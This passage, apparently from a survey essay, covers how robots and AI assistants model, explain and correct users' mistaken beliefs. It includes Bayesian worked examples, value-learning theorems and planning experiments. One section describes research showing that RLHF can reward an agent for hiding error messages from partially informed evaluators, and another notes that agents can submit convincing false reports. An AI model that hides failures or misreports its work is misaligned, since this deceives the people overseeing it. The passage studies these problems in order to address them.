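Suppose a household robot can open the fridge, but its owner thinks it can't. The robot has learned what she expects, so it waits for her to open the door. Its plans never look wrong to her, and each time it waits, she becomes more certain that it can't open the fridge itself. One day she puts some unlabelled medicine in the fridge to keep it away from the robot, which throws out unlabelled bottles. If the robot had opened the fridge in front of her on the first day, she would have been surprised, but she would have known that the medicine wasn't safe there.

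Trust can make such a misunderstanding last longer. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that people ask for fewer explanations from those they trust, and expect people to do the same with robots. If a robot has done what its owner expected for months, she has less reason to question it, even if she has misunderstood it all along.

A minimally complete explanation has a milder form of the same weakness, because it corrects only what is needed to justify one plan. The Fetch operator has learned that the arm must be tucked but not that the torso must be down. If she later drives the robot by hand with its torso raised, it may topple. Explaining every difference would avoid this but make the explanation longer, and minimal explanations were designed to reduce length.

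Reconciliation can also pass the machine's mistakes on to the user, as truth preferences can, because the updates to the user's model have to agree with the machine's model, Mᴿ. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that Mᴿ may be wrong.

Asking users whether they are happy with the explanations would not be enough. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that a misleading explanation may satisfy people if it matches what they want to hear, and advise against training systems to learn which explanations users like. They want explanations to be *sound*, meaning that the stated reason is the real reason for the decision. If a bank's system says it refused a loan because the applicant had no collateral, it should change its decision when she provides some.

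The experiments with people measured whether participants asked for explanations and how they judged a plan on a screen, so they did not test the safety argument directly. A direct test would measure whether explanations help people predict the robot's next plan or notice when its map is wrong.

### When the machine does not know the mental model

The methods so far assume that the machine knows Mᴿₕ. This is reasonable at the start of a rescue, when the robot and the commander have the same floor plan, but not when the user is a stranger who has just met the robot.

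An early solution was to plan for several possible mental models at once. In one of Chakraborti and colleagues' examples, the robot is unsure about four items in the commander's model, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. A *conformant explanation* makes the plan optimal in all 16. One such explanation can also serve several people whose models differ, but it may include things the commander already knows, which could annoy her and reduce her trust. With a *conditional explanation*, the robot first asks her what she knows. If she knows that a certain path has collapsed, the plan may be optimal in every model that is still possible, and the robot need not explain more.

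*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025) uses probabilities instead. The robot tells the user about the actions that most increase the probability she gives to its actual plan and beliefs. Suppose she thinks four plans are equally likely. Mentioning an action that appears only in the real plan identifies that plan, while mentioning one that all four share tells her nothing. An action that is not in the plan would score minus infinity, so the robot gains nothing by lying. By contrast, a robot rewarded for reducing a person's uncertainty can earn that reward with a confident lie. In tests on standard planning problems, the method tended to mention actions close to the goal first, and the user's model improved faster than when the robot described its plan in order from the first action. But Persiani and Hellström still assume that the user knows how the robot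 works and is unsure only about its goal and some of its beliefs.

Other recent work lets corrections go both ways. Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, gives a logical account that separates what is true from what the agent knows, so that a user can correct the agent's model or suggest actions for its plan. The account covers agents with incomplete knowledge and agents with false beliefs. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that neither side is likely to have a complete model of the task. The person can start an exchange by interrupting the robot, and the robot can start one when the person does something it did not expect. A language model then uses the conversation to identify what each side is missing. The version in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through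 Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes an experiment to measure how close each side's model comes to the combined facts. Both sides would start with correct but incomplete information, so the experiment would not show what happens when one of them is wrong.

Assistive robots have to deal with that case. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system for a robot arm on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments. They consider it unrealistic to expect users to provide their whole mental model, so the system works from their questions. When a user asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model picks out the object and the action. It then goes through the robot's records in turn:

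1. Does the robot know this kind of object?
2. Is the action in fact possible now?
3. Has the robot located the object in the current scene?
4. Is an unmet precondition blocking the action?

The first answer that accounts for the disagreement becomes the explanation. In this case, the robot knows about green mugs but has not located one. The user can also object. If the robot says that the microwave is closed and she replies that it is open, the system overwrites its record. This protects her from the robot's mistakes, but a mistaken user could also give the robot a false belief.

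Besch and colleagues ran 40 test episodes three times each in simulation. The system always explained correctly whether an object was in the robot's record of the scene. It named the correct missing precondition in 79% of runs and suggested a suitable way to recover from a failure in 78%. A vision-language model that saw the same images but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tasks. Some errors came from the robot's vocabulary. For instance, it listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as a bag. Adding a short dictionary of unusual terms raised the score for naming missing preconditions from 79% to 92%, though both figures come from only 11 episodes. One of the researchers and the same language model graded the answers, and the team has yet to test the system in a user study.

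Model reconciliation can also explain why no plan exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) does this for systems that combine discrete steps with continuous change, such as a water tank with a controller.

Some researchers now prefer to compare accounts of the situation instead of models. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), which deals with handing over an unfinished task, criticizes work on model reconciliation for assuming that the recipient's way of acting and the true state of the world are known in advance, and that this state doesn't change. Its method combines reports into an estimate of the current state and records where each piece of information came from. It keeps one idea from model reconciliation, that a report should be a targeted update rather than a full transcript of events.

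### Beliefs about the machine and beliefs about the world

With epistemic preferences, a designer specifies which facts people should know. In human-aware planning, a person's belief matters if it affects how the machine's plan looks to her. The two overlap in the rescue example, because the commander's map is part of her mental model and also describes the building.

Making a plan understandable to the user and keeping her beliefs true are separate problems. In the kitchen example, the owner of the plates would have found nothing odd about the robot's plan if she had watched it move them, so by the cost test the plan needed no explanation. But she was out, and the move left her with a false belief about where the plates were. A robot could also leave her a note about the plates and still baffle her by tucking in its arm before every trip.

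The two methods also represent beliefs differently. RP-MEP, the planner behind Klassen and colleagues' method, applies the same description of an action to everyone who notices it, so it cannot directly represent the Fetch operator's mistake about what an action requires. Human-aware planning gives her a separate set of action descriptions, but it usually includes only one level of belief, the machine's model of her beliefs about it.

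Kambhampati describes 2019 work that brings the two closer together. Sreedharan, Chakraborti, Muise and Kambhampati treated explanations as actions within the plan, so that a robot can first change the person's mental model and then act in a way that makes sense under it. The robot could tell its owner about a new cupboard arrangement in the same way, but only if the designer made her knowing about it part of the goal or the preferences.

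## Learning what people want when their beliefs are wrong

To build a robot that respects its owner's preferences about knowledge, a designer first has to learn those preferences. The evidence is the owner's actions, requests and ratings of the results, which all depend on her beliefs as well as her preferences. If she goes to the wrong cupboard for a plate, a program that doesn't account for her false belief will infer that she wanted something else.

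### The wrong cupboard

Suppose, as before, that the robot has moved the plates to the cupboard by the sink while their owner was out. The bowls are still in the cupboard by the window. The owner comes in and opens the window cupboard, and the robot has to work out whether she wants a plate or a bowl. Before she opened it, the robot thought there was an 80% chance she wanted a plate. It assumes that 90% of the time people go to the cupboard where they think an item is, and otherwise they go to the other one.

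The robot uses Bayes' rule to multiply the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of her action under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If it assumes that she knows where everything is, wanting a plate gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and wanting a bowl gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that she wants a plate falls to 0.08 / 0.26, or 31%, so the robot hands her a bowl.

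Now suppose the robot allows for the possibility that she might have a false belief. It saw that she was out, so it assigns a 75% probability to her thinking the plates are still by the window. It then has four explanations to compare.

| She wants | She thinks the plates are | Prior | Chance of opening the window cupboard | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plate | By the window | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.540 | 73% |
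| A plate | By the sink | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 3% |
| A bowl | By the window | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 18% |
| A bowl | By the sink | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 6% |

The robot now puts the probability that she wants a plate at 76%, and the probability that she is mistaken about the plates at 91%, up from 75%. It could hand her a plate or just tell her where they are. *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025) describes this kind of help, in which an agent detects that a person is likely to fail because her model of the task is wrong, and then suggests a minimal correction.

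More data can increase the error caused by a wrong assumption. Suppose two housemates who were also out come in later, want the same thing as she does, and open the window cupboard too. A robot that assumes people have full knowledge is now more than 99% sure that they all want bowls. A robot that allows for false beliefs, and treats each person's belief as independent, still gives plates a probability of 65%.

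This improvement depends on the robot's prior, because a mistaken woman who wants a plate behaves just like a fully informed woman who wants a bowl. The robot considered the mistaken woman 12 times as likely before the cupboard opened (0.60 against 0.05), and it still does afterwards. With a different prior, the same action would have led it to a different conclusion.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

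Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this problem. They split a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and limitations. Her policy π is then

p(R) = π.

The learner is given π in full, so it can already predict everything she will do, and it has to recover *R*. It cannot, because for any reward function there is some planner that produces the same behaviour. In the kitchen, each of these accounts would fit everything the woman ever does:

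- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever she might want.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, including opening the wrong cupboard, and always does what she wants.
- She hates performing exactly those actions, and always does what she most hates.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. All three of these absurd accounts do well on this measure, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account would need more detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine.

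Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are more complicated, and they support this with informal arguments. Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. If we swap a person's likes and dislikes in our description of her, and also assume that she pursues the opposite of what she wants, the description predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer. We therefore cannot even tell from simplicity whether she likes or dislikes something.

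Their poker example involves beliefs directly. Alice has a full house, which only four tens would beat. Her opponent Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe his hand is weaker because of the probabilities. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe his hand is stronger because he seems confident. These preferences are exact opposites, but each, combined with the matching belief, leads her to call.

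A learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these. The kitchen robot assumed that people usually go where they think a thing is, and that someone who was out probably did not learn that it had been moved. The robot could also watch the woman on days when she had seen it put everything away, as one could watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but it would then have to assume that what she wants doesn't change with what she knows. Looking inside the process that produces a decision can also help. If Alice were a program that estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were good, she would evidently want the money, but somebody would still have to establish that the program's variables meant what their names suggested.

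The theorem doesn't rule out value learning, but anyone who claims to have learned preferences from behaviour must have assumed something about beliefs and rationality. People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions. Assuming that people know everything relevant is as substantial a choice as any other, and it gives the wrong answer in the kitchen example.

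### Instructions based on a mistaken view of the robot

People can also state what they want, but they choose their words based on how they expect the machine to respond. On the human-aware account, users often state the wrong objective because their mental model of the machine is inaccurate. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) studies this problem in ordinary planning, where goals are simple lists of facts and nobody has to write a reward function.

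In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves, at the bottom of the cupboard, are poor. She wants the robot to use the good ones but doesn't say so. Instead, she suggests a plan in which the robot fetches a ladder, climbs it, takes the good leaves and makes the tea. The robot can't follow the plan because it can't climb ladders, but it can use the plan as evidence of what she wants.

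Asking her whether tea is all she wants would not help much. She would never think to add that it should be made with water, because she can't imagine making it any other way. But she could easily answer if the robot asked whether she would mind tea made without water. The algorithm therefore asks about particular facts:

1. The robot simulates the user's plan in her model and lists everything that is true at the end. Her real goal must be somewhere in this list.
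2. If the robot can make the whole list true in its own way, it does so without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, it asks whether particular items matter to her, starting with those whose answers it expects to be most useful.
4. It stops when it can achieve everything she has confirmed together with everything it has not asked about, or when she confirms something that it cannot achieve.

To decide what to ask, the robot estimates how likely each fact *f* is to be part of the goal:

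p(f) ∝ exp(−β |C(π) − C(π_f)|)

Here C(π) is the cost of the plan she suggested, C(π_f) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan in her model that achieves both her stated goal and *f*, and β sets how rational the robot assumes she is. Suppose her plan takes 6 steps and the lowest-cost way to make tea with the good leaves also takes 6, while tea with the pot on a tray would take 4. With β set to 1, the good leaves get a weight of 1 and the tray gets a weight of 0.14. The tray gets less weight because she wouldn't have needed the ladder if she only wanted tea on a tray.

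In the tea example, the robot can proceed once she tells it that using the ladder isn't part of what she wants. It asked an average of 4.2 out of 8 possible questions.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems. In each, they hid one condition of the goal from the robot and simulated a user with mistaken beliefs by randomly deleting some preconditions and effects from the action descriptions. The robot needed no questions in 13 of the 25. In one problem about planetary rovers, it asked an average of 29.3 questions instead of the 55 needed to ask about everything. It saved few questions in the block-stacking problems, which had at most 8 items to ask about. In one of these, it asked an average of 7.3 questions out of 8.

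The 13 problems without questions are a weaker result than they seem, because the robot brought about everything the user's plan would have, including things she may not have cared about. If the tea robot could have done this, it would have moved the ladder to the cupboard and left it there. The results cover questions and computing time but not this extra work. The algorithm also starts with a correct copy of the user's mental model, and the tests simulated her answers.

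### When no reward function is right

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the account to reward functions, which it treats as a means to an end. The user wants the machine to reach some states and avoid others, and she writes a reward function that she thinks will achieve this. The function is *misspecified* if maximising it in the machine's actual situation can violate one of those expectations.

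Suppose a machine can press either of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the user has them the wrong way round. She writes a reward function that she expects will lead the machine to the safe state. The machine presses the switch she had in mind and ends up in the unsafe state. A reward function that made it press the other switch would have the result she wants, but she would reject it because she thinks that switch is dangerous. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this case to prove that sometimes no reward function both looks right to the user and works in the machine's model.

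This is a problem for methods that try to recover one "true" reward function from the user and then maximise it. Her goal, that the machine end up in the safe state, still makes sense in both models. But the theorem applies only while she is mistaken. If the machine told her which switch was which, she could write a reward function that worked, so model reconciliation would sometimes be easier than inferring her intentions.

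When the machine does have to infer what the user wants, the proposed algorithm works backwards from the reward function. It considers every policy that would be optimal in the user's model. If any of them passed through a state she wanted to avoid, she would have noticed and changed the reward. So only the states that all of these policies avoid might be forbidden, and only the states that they all visit might be required. The machine then looks for a policy in its own model that avoids all the states in the first set and visits all those in the second. If there isn't one, it asks the user about the states causing the conflict.

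The tests used five types of grid world, in which the simulated user was mistaken about things such as doors, obstacles or puddles. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm asked the user between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, with the most in a grid of 121 squares. The longest runs took just under four minutes on average. A method that queries the user about side effects solved none of the problems within half an hour. A version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence of the intended one, broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. Mechergui and Sreedharan had replaced that method's usual inference with a shortcut, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original. Their own algorithm is guaranteed to break no expectations, but only if the user's model is known, she assumes optimal behaviour, and her answers are correct.

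### What people think will happen anyway

People also leave things out of their requests because they consider them unavoidable. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know about the metro, so she expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre. If she was looking forward to this, she had no reason to say so, because as far as she knew every route went that way. An assistant that knows about the metro may send her by metro, and she would miss the walk.

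Tulli and colleagues call a state a *bottleneck* if every route to the goal passes through it. The bottlenecks in the user's model are candidates for unstated goals. The assistant tries to find a plan that visits all of them, and asks the user about them only if it can't find one. It first asks about any that it cannot reach at all, because it would eventually have to ask about those anyway.

Unlike the two earlier methods, this one doesn't require exact knowledge of the user's model. It can start with a set of possible models and collect the bottlenecks from all of them, though this increases the number of candidates. It assumes that the user can recognise an unstated goal when the assistant names it.

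On grids of 16 squares, the assistant asked an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, depending on the type of environment, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 when it asked about every bottleneck. On grids of 64 squares, it asked 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four types of environment, and no fewer in the fourth. At that size, one stage of the computation took more than five minutes. Each configuration had only three trials, and some differences on the medium-sized grids were only marginally significant. Tulli and colleagues list user studies as a next step, so nobody yet knows how well people would tolerate the questions.

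### Feedback on work that people only partly see

Developers of language models usually rely on ratings instead of stated goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the system learns to maximise that function. People rate what they think the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour.

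*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns in such cases. In one example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages, while the user sees only a log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, no attempt is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because she will waste time discovering the failure. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors.

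If the software doesn't appear in the log, she thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried. She therefore values such a log at 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0 | 2.25 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.5 |

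Her feedback favours hiding errors, although she would be better off seeing them. It would no longer favour hiding them if she thought an empty log meant a hidden failure at least two-thirds of the time. Lang and colleagues found a threshold of this kind in their simulation of the software example, exactly where their theory predicted.

The general theorem uses four quantities. J is the true average value of a policy, and J_obs is its average value as it looks to the evaluator. E⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates the outcomes, and E⁻ is the average amount by which she underestimates them. By definition,

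J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its E⁻ and J are both lower, so it reduces her underestimates but does a worse job. "Deceptive" is broader here than in ordinary use, because the definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

The theorem compares a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It has a higher J_obs than the second but a lower J, and by the equation this can happen only if its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

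This result rests on several assumptions:

- The evaluator forms a belief about what happened from what she sees, and tends to choose the behaviour with the higher expected value under that belief. The bigger the difference, the more reliably she chooses it.
- The same events always look the same to her.
- She interprets what she sees in the same way throughout, whatever policy the system has learned.
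- The training program treats her choices as if she had seen everything, has unlimited comparisons to learn from, and finds the policy that scores best.

Real evaluators are less consistent than this, but Lang and colleagues expect that inconsistency won't lessen the problem. They acknowledge that an evaluator who knew the system's policy and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled. She would realise, for example, that if an agent always hides its errors, an empty log means it has failed. The theorem also doesn't show how large the loss would be, or how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one.

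Overjustification shows how an AI system can go too far in keeping people informed. In another example, an installation produces no log message when it succeeds. If the user assumes that silence means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to print a long log that she would rather not read. A planner that puts heavy weight on its user knowing the truth could make a similar mistake by taking up her time with details she has little use for.

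### Taking evaluators' beliefs into account

If the training program were given information about what the evaluator believed, it could apply her ratings to what she thought had happened. A positive rating for the robot hand would then count in favour of grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

Lang and colleagues show that this can still leave several possible reward functions. Suppose that after a successful installation, the user thinks the agent is equally likely to have suppressed errors or shown them. If she values both outcomes at 6, she rates the success at 6. She would give the same rating if she valued a success with suppressed errors at 12 and one with visible errors at 0, because those values also average 6. If nothing else in her feedback separates these outcomes, a program may choose the wrong pair of values and teach the agent to suppress errors, even if it models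 her beliefs perfectly.

In general, the feedback determines the return function, which gives the total value of each sequence of events, up to a constant and an *ambiguity*. The ambiguity is the set of changes to these values that some reward function could produce and that leave every expected value the evaluator could calculate unchanged. In some environments there is no ambiguity, and small errors in the assumed beliefs then lead only to small errors in the inferred values.

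As a proof of concept, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account, using four toy cases with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them, while the other version found it in three. In one of those three, the theory predicted a remaining ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed the success to luck.

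They also point out that people don't form a belief about everything that happened in a complex environment. Lang and Forré therefore describe the evaluator's beliefs in terms of *features*, which are general properties she cares about, such as whether the ball was grasped. She gives each feature *i* a value Rᵢ. The true value of a sequence of events ξ, and the value that an observation *o* appears to have, are

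G(ξ) = Σᵢ λᵢ(ξ) Rᵢ and Ĝ(o) = Σᵢ εᵢ(o) Rᵢ,

where λᵢ is how far the feature is really present and εᵢ is how far she believes it is. Her feedback reveals Ĝ, and the aim is to recover G.

Suppose a manager rates computer programs for whether they work and whether they are easy to read. If she believes that every program she sees has both qualities or neither, a learner can infer from her ratings only that the two together are worth 8. But if she gives a 6 to a program that she believes works but is hard to read, then working must be worth 6 and being easy to read 2. This holds even if the program doesn't work, as long as the learner knows that she believes it does, so false beliefs can be just as informative as true ones.

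Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if no ambiguity remains. This holds, for instance, when the evaluator's beliefs about different observations can be scaled and added to give every combination of features that can actually occur. If two features always occur together, her ratings do not need to separate them.

Nobody has a full list of the features that a real person uses. Lang and Forré propose using a model that *covers* the true one, meaning it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. If the covering model is also complete, it can be used in place of the true one to infer values. They suggest building it from a large pretrained AI model, because a simple linear translation might be able to recover a person's features from the AI model's internal representations. The proposal is preliminary and the paper is theoretical, so it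 does not show that existing AI models represent people's beliefs well enough for this to work.

### Learning what people want to know

The methods in *Goal Alignment*, *Expectation Alignment* and the paper by Tulli and colleagues infer which physical states people want, at least in their published tests. Learning an epistemic preference is harder, because the evidence is often that somebody did *not* look at something. Ruth's software assistant has had her test result for a week, and she hasn't opened it. She might have several reasons, each calling for a different response.

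| Why Ruth has not looked | What might change her behaviour | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the result has not arrived | Hearing that it has | Tell her that it is there |
| She doesn't care about it | A small reward for looking | Leave it in the file |
| She trusts her doctor to call if it matters | Hearing that the doctor has not seen it | Check that the doctor has it |
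| She is afraid of it | Little, unless the reward is large | Keep the result to itself |

Her behaviour so far fits every row. The tests in the middle column would help, but imperfectly, because a slightly frightened person might look if offered a small reward and a very busy one might not. People's willingness to pay is informative. The participants who gave up $10 to avoid a herpes result were evidently neither indifferent to it nor leaving it to somebody else.

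A system that learns what people want from their behavior can mistake trust for indifference. Suppose a user could check an AI agent's work in one minute but doesn't, because she thinks the agent makes a mistake only 2% of the time. If she is acting sensibly, catching a mistake must be worth less than 50 minutes to her, because 0.02 × 50 = 1. But the agent makes mistakes 20% of the time. A learner that assumes she knows this will infer that catching a mistake is worth less than 5 minutes to her, a limit ten times too low. Her trust could then lead the agent to take less care over its reports.

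Ratings have a different limitation, because people rate a convincing false report just as they would rate a true one. Suppose an agent claims to have read all ten files in a folder. The user thinks there is a 95% chance that this is true, and rates the work 10. A user who values a true report and a false one equally, at 10, and doesn't mind being misled would give that rating. So would a user who values a true report at 11 and a false one at −9, because 0.95 × 11 − 0.05 × 9 = 10. The rating therefore doesn't show whether the user wants to know the truth or only to feel sure, which is an example of the ambiguity that Lang and colleagues describe.

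One way around this is to ask her again after she has found out what really happened. Another is to describe a case in which an agent misled somebody else with a false report, and ask her to rate it. She would know that the report was false, so her answer would show how much this matters to her. Lang and Forré's framework allows such questions because its observations can be simulated situations as well as real ones.

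An assistant could also ask about epistemic preferences directly, as the robot asked about the tea. RP-MEP already turns beliefs into ordinary facts, so "Would you mind if Paul did not know?" is no harder to represent than a question about water. But the question can reveal what the person didn't want to know. If Ruth's assistant only asks whether she wants to see her result when the news is bad, she will soon work out what the question means. The assistant would have to ask before the result arrives, or ask in the same way whatever the result is. Ruth would still be predicting how she would feel, and she might be wrong.

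## Where a machine's model of human belief would come from

Ruth's assistant can ask her what she would like to know, but it can't ask about everything she believes each time it acts, so it needs a model of her beliefs. The planners and robots in the earlier sections need one too. In most of the published tests, researchers wrote this model by hand. A machine in someone's home would have to get it another way, and the table compares three options.

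| Source | What it represents | What it needs | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical model | The statements a person believes, including statements about other people's beliefs | A list of facts, and rules for who notices which actions | It tends to make people perfect reasoners with perfect memories |
| Bayesian model | The probability of each combination of beliefs and goals, given what the person has done | Her possible goals, what she can see, and how sensibly she acts | It misreads people who don't fit its assumptions, and it slows down sharply as possibilities multiply |
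| Language model | Nothing explicit; it produces an answer or an action from a description | A description of the situation in words | It can state correctly what someone believes and then ignore it |

### Perfect reasoners

Suppose Alice knows that the pharmacy closes at noon on public holidays and that Monday is a public holiday. By the possible-worlds definition, she therefore believes that the pharmacy will be closed on Monday afternoon. But she has never put the two facts together, and at three o'clock on Monday she sets off to collect her prescription.

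Logicians call this flaw *logical omniscience*, meaning that agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. In symbols, if B(φ) and B(φ → ψ), then B(ψ). Applied repeatedly, this rule has the absurd result that anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic also believes every theorem that follows from them, including those that no mathematician has proved yet.

Because of this flaw, an assistant with a truth preference for Alice to know when the pharmacy is closed would count that preference as already satisfied and would not tell her about a closure.

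RP-MEP, the planner behind Klassen and colleagues' method, mostly avoids this problem because its statements can't contain "if". It can record that Alice believes Monday is a holiday, but not that she believes the pharmacy closes early if it is. It can therefore make the opposite mistake. If the assistant tells her that Monday is a holiday, she may realise at once that the pharmacy will close early. The planner won't record that new belief unless the designer wrote the inference into the action, so the assistant may then tell her something she has already worked out.

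People in logical models also tend to have perfect memories. In the justified perspective model, which calculates beliefs from what people last saw, a woman who saw the spare fuses in the hall cupboard two years ago would still count as knowing where they are. A designer could add an event that makes her forget, but would have to decide when it happens.

Inconsistent beliefs are even harder to represent. Suppose Alice believes she is free all day on Tuesday, and has told a friend so, but also believes she has a dentist's appointment that morning. No possible world fits both beliefs, and the usual logic of belief requires at least one that does, so a model that uses this logic has to drop one of them. In the test problems for RP-MEP, agents either replace an old belief with a new one or reject the new one. Alice instead keeps both, and acts on one when her friend phones and on the other when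 she sees the appointment card on her fridge.

### Working backwards from actions

In the last section, a robot saw a woman open the cupboard by the window and compared four explanations, each pairing something she might want with something she might believe. That was a small example of *Bayesian theory of mind*. A planner takes a goal and some beliefs and finds actions that make sense given both, while *inverse planning* infers the goal and beliefs from the actions. For each combination of goal and beliefs, the program calculates how likely the person would have been to act as she did, then applies Bayes' rule.

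*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used inverse planning to predict how people judge statements about someone else's beliefs. Participants watched an animated player move through a maze towards one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and the keys were hidden in boxes. Participants were not told which gem the player wanted or what the player thought was in the boxes.

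The program works as follows:

1. It lists every combination of a goal, an arrangement of the keys, and an initial belief, which gives a probability to each arrangement.
2. For each combination, it simulates how the belief changes. If the player opens a box and finds it empty, every arrangement with a key in that box drops to zero.
3. It calculates how likely the player's next move would be under that combination.
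4. It raises the probability of the combinations that made the actual move likely, and lowers the others.

The third step uses the formula

P(a | b, g) ∝ exp(−β Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the cost of reaching the goal *g* by the shortest route after action *a*, if the keys are arranged as in *s*. The player assigns probability b(s) to that arrangement. The sum is therefore the cost the player expects, and β sets how reliably the player chooses the move with the lowest expected cost.

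In one maze, the player first walks away from box 3. Participants and the program both took this as a sign that the player thought box 3 was empty. The player then finds nothing in box 2 and turns back towards box 3, which lowered confidence that the player *now* thinks box 3 is empty. Confidence that the player *initially* thought so fell less, because someone who had been sure box 3 was empty might still go back after finding box 2 empty.

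To evaluate sentences, Ying and colleagues had a language model translate them into formulas about probability. "Believes" means a probability of at least 0.75, "might" at least 0.2 and "must" at least 0.95. Bob is 62% sure the cup is in the kitchen, so he would count as thinking it might be there but not as believing it is.

The program's ratings correlated at 0.76 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best result for GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, was 0.52, even though its prompt included human ratings of other statements about the same maze. Another version of the program, which ignored the player's need to fetch keys first, scored 0.40.

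Assuming that all the player's beliefs were true reduced the correlation to 0.10. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Tan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, had made that assumption, and its model still matched people's judgements much better than pure logical deduction did. The newer mazes, where the assumption failed almost completely, were designed to include players who were ignorant or falsely confident.

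The figure of 0.76 is somewhat inflated because Ying and colleagues chose the probability thresholds and β to fit the same ratings, although they report that the program keeps its advantage under unfavourable settings. A more basic limitation is that the experiment measured agreement with onlookers, and nobody could check what an animated player really believed. A robot with this program would tend to make the same guesses as a human observer, including the wrong ones.

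The program also considers every combination of goal, key arrangement and belief, so it slows down quickly as the number of arrangements grows. It represents a belief by dividing probability among the arrangements in steps of one third. With three possible arrangements, this gives 10 possible beliefs and, with four goals, 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 combinations. With nine arrangements there are 165 beliefs and 5,940 combinations, and the program took up to 20 seconds to process each of the player's moves. A hundred arrangements would give nearly 69 million combinations, and at the same rate each move would take more than two days. Ying and colleagues expect larger problems to need approximations.

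Using probabilities does not remove the assumption of logical omniscience either. The program calculates the probability of a statement by adding up the probabilities of the worlds where the statement is true. So if Alice is certain about the holiday and the pharmacy's hours, the program treats her as certain that the pharmacy will be closed. Ying and colleagues list people's limited reasoning about logical implications among the things their program leaves out.

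A person's actions also reveal little about beliefs she has had no occasion to act on, and the same actions can fit different combinations of beliefs and preferences. The wheelchair robot built by Besch and colleagues relies on the user's questions instead, so it detects a mistaken belief only when she mentions it.

### The dispute over language models

A language model needs no list of goals or key arrangements, and it has been trained on a great deal of text about how people behave. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the debate over whether such models have a theory of mind to Michal Kosinski's 2023 report that models such as GPT-3.5 could pass classic tests used with children, without having been trained for them. Tomer Ullman replied the same year that language models failed when he made trivial changes to the tests.

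Stories like the one about the marble, the basket and the box are common in the text that language models learn from, so a model may recognise the story and give the usual answer without working out what anyone believes. Researchers have since tried to build tests that are harder to recognise, and to check whether models that can say what people believe also use that information.

### Saying what someone believes and using it

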